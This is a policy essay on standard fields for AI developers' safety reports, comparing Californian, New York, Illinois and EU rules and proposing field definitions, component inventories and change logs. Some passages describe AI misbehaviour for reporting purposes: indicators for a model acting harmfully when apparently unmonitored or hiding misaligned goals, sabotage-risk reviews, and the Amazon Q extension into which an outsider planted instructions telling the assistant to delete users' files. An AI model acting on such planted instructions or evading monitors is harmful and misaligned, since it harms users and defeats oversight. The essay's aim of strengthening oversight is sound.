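# Standardised safety reporting for AI developers: which fields to require, how often to revise them, and how to keep reports comparable

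## What AI developers must report now, and what a common schema would add

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish two main kinds of safety document. A model report, which most companies call a system card or model card, covers one model and describes what the company tested before release, what the tests found and which risks remain. A safety framework is a standing policy that covers all of a company's models. It sets out which dangers the company looks for, what test result would cross a threshold, and what the company will do when a model crosses it. The leading developers began publishing both voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now require versions of them.

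Both documents are mostly free prose, in whatever order and vocabulary the company prefers. A reporting schema would replace part of that prose with a fixed list of fields that every developer fills in, each with a definition, a unit, a scope and a reporting period. No complete schema is in force, although several laws contain parts of one.

Suppose two developers each mention in a model report that outsiders tested a new model before release. A common schema might instead require the number of business days, up to the release date, on which outside testers had access to the released version.

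| | Developer A (invented) | Developer B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Free narrative | "External experts tested the model extensively before launch." | "We gave independent specialists early access to the model." |
| Defined field: external test access, in business days | 4 | 21 |

A reported four days of testing and B reported 21, though someone who read only the two sentences would probably guess that A did more. The figures don't show who the testers were or what they tried, and four days with a strong team may reveal more than 21 days with a weak one. But the field's definition does settle some questions that the sentences leave open. For instance, it covers only the released version of the model, so days spent testing an earlier draft do not count. Without that limit, A and B could enter similar figures that describe different things.

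### Three state laws on one template

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, treats the three laws as variants of a single template that has in effect become a national standard. All three apply to developers whose model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. They place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws require risk assessments only for catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level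 help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A developer can therefore comply fully without reporting anything about smaller harms.

California's law, SB 53, came first, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The statute, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and incident response. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

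SB 53 also obliges every frontier developer, large or not, to publish a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. The report has seven basic items:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

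Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. They may put this in their system cards, so each company can keep its existing format. Each company also decides, in its own framework, when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

Developers must also file two kinds of report with the state, both exempt from California's public-records law. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines narrowly, to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of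 death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The incident form has four set items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The public will instead get an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information, beginning on 1 January 2027.

The legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and the New York bill uses nearly the same phrase. The operative clauses achieve this only for the simplest facts, such as release dates and supported languages, which anyone can compare across models. Companies report the result of a bioweapons assessment as a summary, and they choose its length, units and level of detail.

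New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to the Californian model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same seven items and the same four summaries. It departs from California in a few places that bear on reporting:

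- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics.
- Incident reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and the developer has 72 hours to file them.
- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries on something other than a quarterly schedule needs that office's agreement, whereas in California it need only give notice in writing.
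- Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and renew it every two years.

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from an insurance-education publisher, adds that the new office may adopt rules to implement the Act. This power may matter more for a common schema than the shorter deadline, because the office might use it to define terms that the statute leaves to each developer, though the reporting clauses do not require it to do so.

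The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires the same transparency report and quarterly summaries, and developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Only Illinois requires large developers to have an annual independent audit and to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format makes it easier to collect many reports by computer, but it helps less with comparing them, because the Act prescribes no labels, units or definitions for the file's contents, which may be only paragraphs of prose.

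Under the closing section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the whole Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the framework and audit clauses have a later date, 1 January 2028. The clauses on transparency reports and incidents have no date of their own, so on a plain reading they bind developers from the start of 2027. Published accounts give different dates. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, and a table in the National Law Review puts transparency reports and incident reports at 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 for the disclosure statement and 2028 for the framework and the audit, without a separate date for the rest.

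It is unclear how the requirement for risk summaries in a large developer's transparency report will apply in Illinois in 2027, because the summaries cover assessments made under the developer's framework and Illinois does not yet require a framework for that year. This may matter little in practice, since a developer of that size will usually have one already under Californian law.

### The European Union's form and its model report

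The EU's AI Act covers more models. According to Kodama and Chen, its safety requirements apply above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, to any model that a company deploys in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign the Code and must show that it complies in another way. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the European Commission gained enforcement powers a year later.

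The nearest thing to a schema now in use is the Code's Model Documentation Form. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a signatory that places a general-purpose model on the market must have documented at least everything the form lists, though it may choose a different layout. The entries cover such matters as the model's name and release date, its architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its training data, and the computing power and energy that went into training. Against each entry the form marks which of three recipients the information is for:

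- The AI Office receives what it needs when it makes a request.
- National authorities obtain information through the AI Office, and only where their supervisory tasks strictly require it.
- Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, receive the part intended for them. They can ask for more where they need it to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer.

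Signatories don't have to make the documentation public, but they must consider publishing some or all of it. They must also update it as the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, so that an investigator could later see what a company had on file at a given date.

A common schema could follow the form in specifying, for each field, who may see the answer. A developer that objects to publishing a detail about its security can still give that detail to a regulator, in the same units other developers use. The form is limited because it describes what a model is and how the developer made it, while safety testing is mostly covered elsewhere.

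The Code requires a Safety and Security Model Report for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and the developer sends this report to the AI Office. It describes the model and its behaviour, explains why the developer judges the risk acceptable and how the developer identified, analysed and reduced it, and includes any available reports by outside evaluators. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

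The Model Report is more detailed than an American transparency report, but it is still mostly an argument in the developer's own words. It also covers somewhat different risks. Kodama and Chen note that the Code includes harmful manipulation, which the Californian definition does not mention. A company could therefore file two accurate reports on the same model and discuss manipulation in only one of them.

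The Code contains some numbers that could become fields in a schema. It recommends, as a condition of good testing, that evaluators have at least 20 business days of access to a model before its release. By that measure the invented developer B, with 21 days, would pass and developer A would fall far short. But the Code has no standard field in which every developer publishes the number of days it gave evaluators. Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each incident report must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

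### What the four regimes require, by kind of information

Someone outside a company who wants to judge whether a release is safe, and whether the company could cope if it proved not to be, needs at least six kinds of information:

- **Evaluation coverage** is the share of relevant risks, model versions and configurations that the developer actually tested.
- **Red-teaming depth** is how hard testers tried to make the system fail: their skill, access, time and number of attempts.
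- **Change management** is the process by which a company records, assesses, approves and retests changes to a system already in use.
- **Dependency versions** identify the separate components on which a system relies, such as a base model, a safety filter or a software library.
- **Incident counts** are the number of things that went wrong over a stated amount of use.
- **Rollback tests** are timed rehearsals of halting a system or returning it to an earlier version.

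The table sets these against the four regimes. For the three states, the entries on testing and change apply to large frontier developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation coverage | Narrative | Narrative | Narrative, machine-readable | Narrative |
| Red-teaming depth | Narrative, on third-party involvement only | Narrative, on third-party involvement only | Narrative, on third-party involvement only | Narrative |
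| Change management | Narrative, on what counts as a substantial change | Narrative, on what counts as a substantial change | Narrative, on what counts as a substantial change | Narrative |
| Dependency versions | Not required | Not required | Not required | Defined field, for base models and required software |
| Incident counts | Not required; set items for each critical incident | Not required; set items for each critical incident | Not required; set items for each critical incident | Not required; narrative for each serious incident |
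| Rollback tests | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The EU regime is the only one that requires any of the six as a defined field, and it covers only part of that field, dependencies. The EU form has an entry for any earlier general-purpose model from which the developer made the new one, and another for software that a user needs to run it. It has no entry for the safety filters and tools that surround a model in a finished product, although changing a filter can alter what users can extract from the model.

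A state agency could add up the incident reports it receives, and the annual summaries will presumably include such a total. New York's first summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. But the summaries are anonymous and cover only events serious enough to meet the legal definition. Readers will not be able to tell from them whether one developer had more incidents than another, or how much each developer's systems were used.

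The empty row for rollback is perhaps the most surprising, because all three state laws require large developers to describe how they respond to critical incidents. A company can satisfy that clause by describing a procedure it has never tried. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, comes closer. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to the National Law Review's list of pending bills. The same list includes the FRONTIER Act, which would create a uniform national standard with mandatory model cards, independent audits and incident reporting. As summarised there, neither bill provides for a published record of timed rehearsals.

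### "Trust but verify", and the objection that forms come too early

Legislators had a reason for letting companies report so much in prose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench practices that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by producing evidence first. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies means to check their claims. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, an expert report that preceded the law, first outlined this approach. On this view, differences between companies' frameworks are useful, because nobody yet knows which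 thresholds and tests work best and policymakers can learn from the variety.

A common schema would help most with checking what developers report. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule is hard to enforce when the statements are vague. An attorney general would struggle to prove that developer A's experts did not test the model "extensively". If A had written "21 business days", an investigator could compare the figure with the records of who had access to the model and when.

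The case against fixed forms starts from the same dilemma, which Singer and colleagues apply to AI policy in general but which readily extends to reporting. A regulator who defines a field for test results has to pick a test. Within a year or two, models may have outgrown it, or researchers may find that better elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort that bring out a model's full ability) would have produced much higher scores. Developers would still spend staff time producing a number that is no longer useful, and some might tune their models to improve it. A subtler problem is that two figures in one column look comparable even when they come from quite different test conditions, a difference that a paragraph of prose could have explained.

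This objection is serious for some fields and weak for others. A score on a test of biological knowledge depends on methods that researchers are still working out, so a definition that fixed those methods today would probably become outdated. But a company can simply record which version it released, how many days outsiders had access to it, and how long its last rollback rehearsal took, so these fields don't have to wait for a better science of evaluation. Incident counts fall in between, because incidents are easy to add up but it is hard to agree on what qualifies as one.

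Waiting would also weaken the later, better-informed policy that the evidence is supposed to serve. If developers record their outside testing, incidents and rehearsals in incompatible ways for the next three years, a regulator in 2029 will have no baseline for judging whether anything has improved, and no dependable way to reconstruct one.

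## How to decide whether a field belongs in the schema

Every field takes staff time at each company that fills it in, and a regulator that later drops a field loses the record it was building. The regulator therefore needs grounds for rejecting fields. The state laws offer little help. California Assembly staff wrote in their analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its disclosures.

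Nuclear regulation has more to offer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, judges power plants partly by performance indicators, which are figures that plants report under common definitions. When NRC staff chose the first set, they looked for indicators that they could measure objectively, that allowed a threshold for action by the regulator or the plant, that gave a reasonable sample of performance, and that were valid and verifiable. With some rewording, and with additions about gaming and cost, these criteria yield five tests for a field in an AI schema:

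- A named reader can use the answer to make a named decision.
- Two competent people with the same records would fill it in alike.
- An outsider can check the answer.
- A company would find it hard to improve the figure without improving safety.
- The cost of answering is proportionate to the risk.

### The tests applied to two headcounts

A committee might well propose "number of safety staff" as a field. A less obvious candidate is the number of employees and contractors who can use a version of a model with reduced safety filters, which developers keep for testing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends reporting how many people have access to such versions.

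Suppose a developer reports that the number of people who can use a version of its model that gives help the public version would refuse rose from 30 to 400 in one quarter. A regulator would have reason to inspect the developer's access controls. If the developer instead reported that its safety staff rose from 80 to 100, it is hard to name anyone who would act differently, because nobody knows how many safety staff a developer needs.

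The staff figure would also depend on who filled in the form. One person might count only the researchers who study dangerous behaviour, while another might include the engineers who maintain filters and the lawyers who write the reports, so the invented developer B could honestly answer 40 or 300. The access count is ambiguous too, for example about whether to include people who have permission but never use it, but a drafter can settle most of these questions in a line or two.

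However carefully a field is defined, some disputes will remain. One NRC indicator is the number of unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours in which the reactor is critical, or sustaining a chain reaction. *Archived FAQs* (2007), a 170-page collection of questions about the indicators, includes a case in which the operator PSEG argued that a shutdown did not count because the reactor was already subcritical when staff tripped it. Kozak, in *Construction Reactor Oversight Process (cROP) Performance Indicators*, a set of NRC slides, advised that indicators should capture what happened, not what might have happened, and that nobody should need FAQs to understand them. To measure how well it was doing, the NRC planned to have its staff count discrepancies and questions every quarter, with the first year as a benchmark. Low numbers would suggest that different users got the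 same value from the same data. An AI regulator could easily do the same.

An inspector can compare the access count with the logs of who held permission. Payroll records would confirm that B employs 300 people, but not that their work improves safety. California already applies a similar test to the definitions that determine which companies SB 53 covers. Under the text in AGORA, the state's Department of Technology must review those definitions every year and aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The law sets no such aim for the contents of the reports.

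A company can raise its safety headcount just by changing job titles, but to lower its access count it has to revoke people's access, which reduces the chance of misuse. If the field requires the count on the last day of the quarter, the company could suspend access that morning and restore it the next day. Requiring the highest count on any day of the quarter closes this loophole.

Both headcounts take little work to produce. An uplift study takes a lot, because it is a controlled experiment on whether a model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. Delaney and colleagues would require a new study only after a significant advance in capability and would let developers cite earlier results that remain valid.

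The number of safety staff therefore passes only the cost test and should stay out of the schema. Staffing may still matter, and an AI regulator could leave it to inspectors. When the NRC has no valid indicator for a problem, it leaves the problem to its inspectors, who can look at how a plant works.

### The parts of a field entry

Most of the work of making a field usable is writing its entry. The following example is an illustrative entry for the access count, not an existing requirement.

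| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ACCESS-03, a code that the regulator never reuses for another field |
| Definition | Employees and contractors whose accounts let them run the model with reduced safety filters, whether or not they did so |
| Unit | People, each counted once |
| Scope | The highest-risk model in internal use, across the developer and its affiliates |
| Period | A calendar quarter; report the highest number on any single day |
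| Evidence held | Permission logs, kept for five years |
| Recipient | Regulator only |
| Not done, because | A reason in the developer's own words, such as "our logs do not separate this group" |

The evidence stays with the company, but the entry commits the company to keeping records that an inspector could request. The five-year period matches SB 53, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

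The last part lets a company say openly that it has left a question unanswered. If A reports zero and B leaves a blank, a reader can't tell whether B has no such users, did not count them or overlooked the question. Delaney and colleagues want developers to explain every omission so that readers can tell a deliberate one from a gap in the assessment. They cite an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, said that the model's limited ability to act on its own made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. A regulator can also follow up on a "not done" entry. If every company gave the same reason for one, that would suggest that the field itself needs changing.

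### Deriving fields from a model of the risk

The five tests can rule out poor fields but can't identify useful ones that are missing. A committee that starts from what companies already publish will probably repeat their omissions. Delaney and colleagues start instead from the ways harm could occur. Their guide covers developers' internal use of their own models, which often begins well before release. Anthropic, for instance, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model.

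One proposal covers two threat vectors: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an insider who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could sabotage AI research, contribute directly to a catastrophe such as a large cyberattack, or copy the model's weights out of the company. For each vector, a report should address three risk factors: means (the ability to do the harm, including covertly), motive (the inclination to do it) and opportunity (the chance to do it undetected, given the company's controls). This gives six groups of indicators, and the table shows a selection of them.

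| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaviour | Scores on AI research and software tasks; how much of its reasoning people can read | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; misbehaviour in ordinary use | What it can run or change; how much of its code enters production without human review; how many known bad actions the monitors catch |
| Insider threat | Help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what public models give; resistance to jailbreaks | Vetting for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules; number of people flagged as a concern | Number of people at each access tier; logging of use; penetration tests that simulate an insider |

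The guide recommends more than any law requires, and not every report is expected to cover every item. It proposes a full update within 14 days when a change significantly undermines the previous safety argument, with quarterly reports as a backstop.

The five tests can be used to decide which of these indicators should become fields. The share of known bad actions that a monitor catches is a good candidate, provided that the false-alarm rate appears beside it, as the guide suggests. Otherwise a company could reach 100% by flagging everything. The number of insiders flagged as a concern is a weaker candidate, because a low number, which Delaney and colleagues treat as reassuring, could also mean that the company has stopped looking. Delaney and colleagues concede that the share of engineering tasks a model can solve in the company's own code is hard to define, because someone has to decide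 how to weight the tasks and how much human review to allow before the work no longer counts as the model's own.

Arguments about the three risk factors will also become outdated at different rates. According to the guide, arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm are the most likely to fail as models improve, while arguments that it lacks the opportunity hold up best when the company regularly attacks its own controls. A schema built mostly on capability scores would therefore depend on the evidence likely to become outdated first.

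Delaney and colleagues also want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, a common practice in nuclear and aviation safety. Two competent people would write different counterarguments, so this can't be an ordinary field, but it belongs beside the fields as required prose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions of its own accord, shows why this is needed. METR objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its employees, and doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. A developer that followed the guide would have to raise such objections in its own report.

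### Who sees each answer

An early proposal on this question came before any of the state laws. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sorted safety information into three categories by recipient:

- **Development and deployment**, such as current training runs and planned uses, would go only to government.
- **Risks and harms**, including test results, incidents and near misses, would go to government, other developers and independent experts.
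- **Mitigations**, such as safeguards, security standards and staff screening, would go to the same three groups.

Only developers that contributed information would receive any. Reports could go to rivals and experts without the developer's name, but trusted government bodies would see the name. Kolt and colleagues suggested protecting developers from legal liability if reporting were compulsory, since a company's report of a fault could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it.

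Parts of this proposal have since become law in the three states, which require incident reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk. The EU's documentation form gives the AI Office many of the development details that Kolt and colleagues reserved for governments. But the state laws don't set up a way for developers to exchange information, and most near misses fall outside their definition of a critical incident. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which counts even if nobody is hurt. SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to its own ban on misleading statements, so it is much narrower than a general safe harbour. The laws go further than the proposal in one respect, by requiring developers to publish a report.

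A schema could make every field public unless there is a stated reason to restrict it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), takes a similar approach and lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, techniques for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that later models might learn from. Evaluators can publish how they built and validated a dataset without releasing it.

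Delaney and colleagues put their insider-threat indicators in a confidential annex for regulators, because details of vetting and monitoring would help a malicious insider. Kolt and colleagues would also share details of staff screening with rival developers and outside experts. The annex seems the safer default for figures about a company's defences, since every extra recipient could leak them and companies can exchange general lessons without sharing the figures. The access count would therefore go only to the regulator, while the number of days of outside testing or the duration of a rollback rehearsal could be public.

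The public version should still list a restricted field, mark it as filed, and give the reason for withholding it. SB 53 already requires developers to describe the nature of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

### Attesting to what the public cannot see

A company's stated reason for secrecy is only its own claim, so readers need someone independent to check it. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR examined the general scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted material was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report.

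METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though part of one could have been published with little downside. It accepted the labels on the four passages withheld to protect intellectual property, but would have added operational security to the fifth label, "public safety reasons". METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, but was unsure about a supporting claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. In May, METR (2026) published another such review, of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research.

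This method covers only what a company wrote down and then removed. METR did not assess whether the report should have included facts that Anthropic disclosed only in private correspondence. For example, an automated scan had failed on 4% of training environments, and experiments on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. The public knows of both because METR mentioned them. A required field would help because a company would have to enter a figure or explain its absence.

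METR then extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report states once, at the top, that except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn silently, that judging a redaction's importance was subjective, and that the need to keep good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back. Anthropic has also tried using Claude as an inside reviewer. One of its risk reports includes a review by Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a reviewer might catch errors that people lack the time to find, but it can't provide independent attestation.

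Legislators have been slower to require outside checks. An earlier draft of SB 53 included annual third-party audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly committee chose to give the audit industry time to grow, but the enacted reporting duties include no audits. The Illinois audit, due from 2028, removes some of METR's difficulties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies.

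Illinois's state agencies receive the audit report only with redactions, so the auditor may know more than the regulator. The Act permits only necessary redactions, and the audit covers compliance with that clause, but the Act does not list a verdict on redactions among the report's contents. A schema could require the auditor to state, for each restricted field, whether the records support the answer, whether the reason for secrecy is valid, and whether publication would change a reader's view of the risk.

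## Versions, dependencies and changes: identifying the system a report describes

An auditor checking an answer against a company's records first has to know which system the answer describes. The model's commercial name isn't enough to identify the system, because the product people use under that name has several parts. The central part is the model itself, which for practical purposes is a very large file of weights. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message), filters that screen requests and answers, tools such as web search, and the software libraries that run it all. The developer can change each part separately, and users get whatever combination is running that day.

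Suppose developer A finishes its safety tests on 1 March and finds that its system refuses 98% of dangerous requests. Over the next three weeks, A trains the model a little further to make it more helpful, loosens a filter that had been blocking chemistry students, and releases the result. The 98% in A's model report correctly describes the system it tested, but no customer ever used that system. Similarly, if A ran four versions during a quarter and one of them caused most of the incidents, a single total for the quarter would not show this.

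The word "model" is too broad to identify the system a report describes, especially in Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to write such a policy, quotes the European Commission's view that a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and that anything the provider later develops from that run is the same model. A company could therefore release two products a year apart, with quite different abilities, that are one model under EU law. The Code requires a Model Report to describe the versions on the market and how their safeguards and risks differ, but it doesn't prescribe a scheme for numbering them.

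A schema could require developers to give the whole combination a single system version and to change it whenever any part changes. Every other field would then cite that version.

### Compiling an inventory of components

Software companies already have a tool for part of this job called a software bill of materials (SBOM), a structured list of the components in a piece of software. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from several countries updated their general SBOM guidance in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The guidance applies to all software, but the agencies acknowledge that AI systems may need additional elements.

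The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed a set of these in May. Its guidance is voluntary and groups the elements into seven clusters, covering the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. It doesn't set an order of work, but a developer could proceed like this:

1. Give the whole system a name, a version and a timestamp, and renew the timestamp after every update to the model or another component.
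2. List the components, including databases, tools and any smaller models that act as filters.
3. For each model, record its producer, version, last update and at least one identifier that a computer can look up. Add a hash, which is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly produces a different hash, so two people can confirm that they hold the same weights by comparing strings.
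4. Record how the parts relate: which component includes which, which earlier model the developer fine-tuned to make this one, and where data flows, including calls to outside services.
5. Describe the datasets, the infrastructure, the security controls and the performance measures.
6. Sign and date the inventory, and note whether its author compiled it before, during or after the software was built.

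The last detail matters because an inventory compiled from source code may differ from one compiled from the finished product. The useful inventory for safety reporting describes the running system.

Developers usually write these lists in either SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, or CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both formats have extensions for AI. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, while CycloneDX treats a machine-learning model as a type of component and lets the author attach a model card to it. Another organisation's software can read entries in either format, but most of the AI-specific entries are optional, so a regulator would still have to choose which ones to require.

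For the invented developer A, a short inventory might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Version | Hash (first characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer A | 4.2 | 9c1e |
| System prompt | Developer A | 118 | 47ab |
| Output filter | Developer A | 2.6 | e05d |
| Library that runs the model | Open-source project | 0.9.4 | b72f |
| Web-search service | Outside company | Unknown | Unknown |

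A calls this combination system version 4.2-031. If A edits the system prompt, the prompt becomes version 119 and the system becomes 4.2-032. A reader can then see that last month's test result belongs to a slightly different system, and an inspector can see which part differs. The public report might give only the system version, while the regulator receives the full inventory. When A later hands over the prompt, the inspector can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the one A listed.

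### What an inventory misses

A's table goes further than the G7 guidance, which has no element for a system prompt and mentions filters mainly as examples of security controls, which a developer may describe in words alone. This is because the guidance is meant to help organisations find and fix security weaknesses in what they buy, and a system prompt rarely has a weakness listed in a database. A safety schema would need a version and a hash for both the system prompt and the filters, because they are among the easiest parts of a system to change. It would also need to record settings such as how much computing the model may use on an answer, since a model that reasons for longer can often do more.

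Some of the G7 elements may also be too loose for a common form. Allan Friedman, who formerly led work on SBOMs at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, considers many of the clusters hard to measure or define across organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. This objection seems strongest for the measures of security and performance. It is much weaker for versions and hashes, which a computer can generate. The working group considered but left out an element for how much a system can decide on its own, partly because countries may handle the matter differently, for example through safety rules.

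The two "unknown" entries for the search service show a gap that is harder to close. Under the G7 guidance, an author should write "unknown" when a producer gives no version or when the author has no access to the file. This is better than a blank, but the supplier could rebuild the service several times in a year while the entry stayed "unknown". A's system would then behave differently without any change to its inventory or system version.

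A could reduce this risk with a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes. It could also send the system the same few hundred test requests every day and look for shifts in the answers. Neither method is reliable alone. Suppliers forget to give notice, models' answers vary between runs even when nothing has changed, and a small set of requests will miss many changes. The schema could include a field for which outside components a developer monitors in this way, so that a regulator knows where silent changes are most likely to go unnoticed.

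An inventory can also correctly list a component that someone has tampered with. In July 2025 Amazon released version 1.84.0 of an extension that adds its AI coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. An outsider had inserted instructions into the extension's open-source code that told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, and the release included them. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. Amazon withdrew the version and issued 1.85.0.

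With an inventory, customers could have searched for version 1.84.0 afterwards, but they could not have used it to detect the problem beforehand. The extension came from Amazon, so its hash would have matched the official release, and the attacker did not need to change the model's weights. The control over who could change the product failed, and an inventory doesn't record such controls.

### What to record about each change

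A schema therefore needs a second kind of record, covering the change from one system version to the next. None of the four regimes requires such a record for every change. The EU Code comes closest, since each updated Model Report must contain a changelog that gives a version number, the date, and how and why the developer updated the report. But the changelog covers only changes to the report, and many changes to a system never lead to a report update.

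The table gives an illustrative set of fields, filled in by the invented developer B.

| Field | What the developer enters | Developer B's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | System version before and after | 7.0-112 to 7.0-113 |
| What changed | The component, and the change in a sentence | Output filter now blocks a chemistry answer only at a risk score of 0.7, up from 0.5 |
| Why | The reason in the developer's own words | Students complained about refusals |
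| Risk class | High, medium or routine, under set criteria | High |
| Approver | The person's role, and whether they answer to the team that wanted the change | Head of safeguards; does not |
| Tests rerun | Each test, and a reason for any that B skipped | Chemical weapons test; biology skipped because its filter is separate |
| Time from change to retest | Hours from first outside use to the end of the last required test, with a minus sign if the tests finished first | −20 |

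The approver's independence matters because the people who want a change usually have a deadline. The Code applies a similar idea to executives. One of its conditions for presuming that a company has allocated responsibility properly is that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

The time to retest is probably the most informative number here. B's −20 means the tests ended 20 hours before any customer used the new filter. A figure of +300 would mean customers used an untested system for nearly two weeks. A company could make this number look better by rerunning one quick test and counting that as the retest, so the criteria for each risk class should fix the required tests in advance. Developers should also report the longest delay alongside the median, because the median could hide one dangerous change among hundreds of harmless ones.

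Even a complete set of these records can fail to show gradual drift. Twenty changes, each too small to justify a full retest, may add up to a system quite unlike the one the developer last tested in full. The record could address this by naming the last fully tested version and counting the changes since then. METR's template has one cumulative trigger for testing, which requires a lighter round of tests each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The template also has the developer run lighter tests after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams.

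### When a change requires a new report

Most changes will appear only in a log. If a change is large enough, the law requires a new public report or an update to a confidential one, and the American and European tests for what counts as large enough are quite different.

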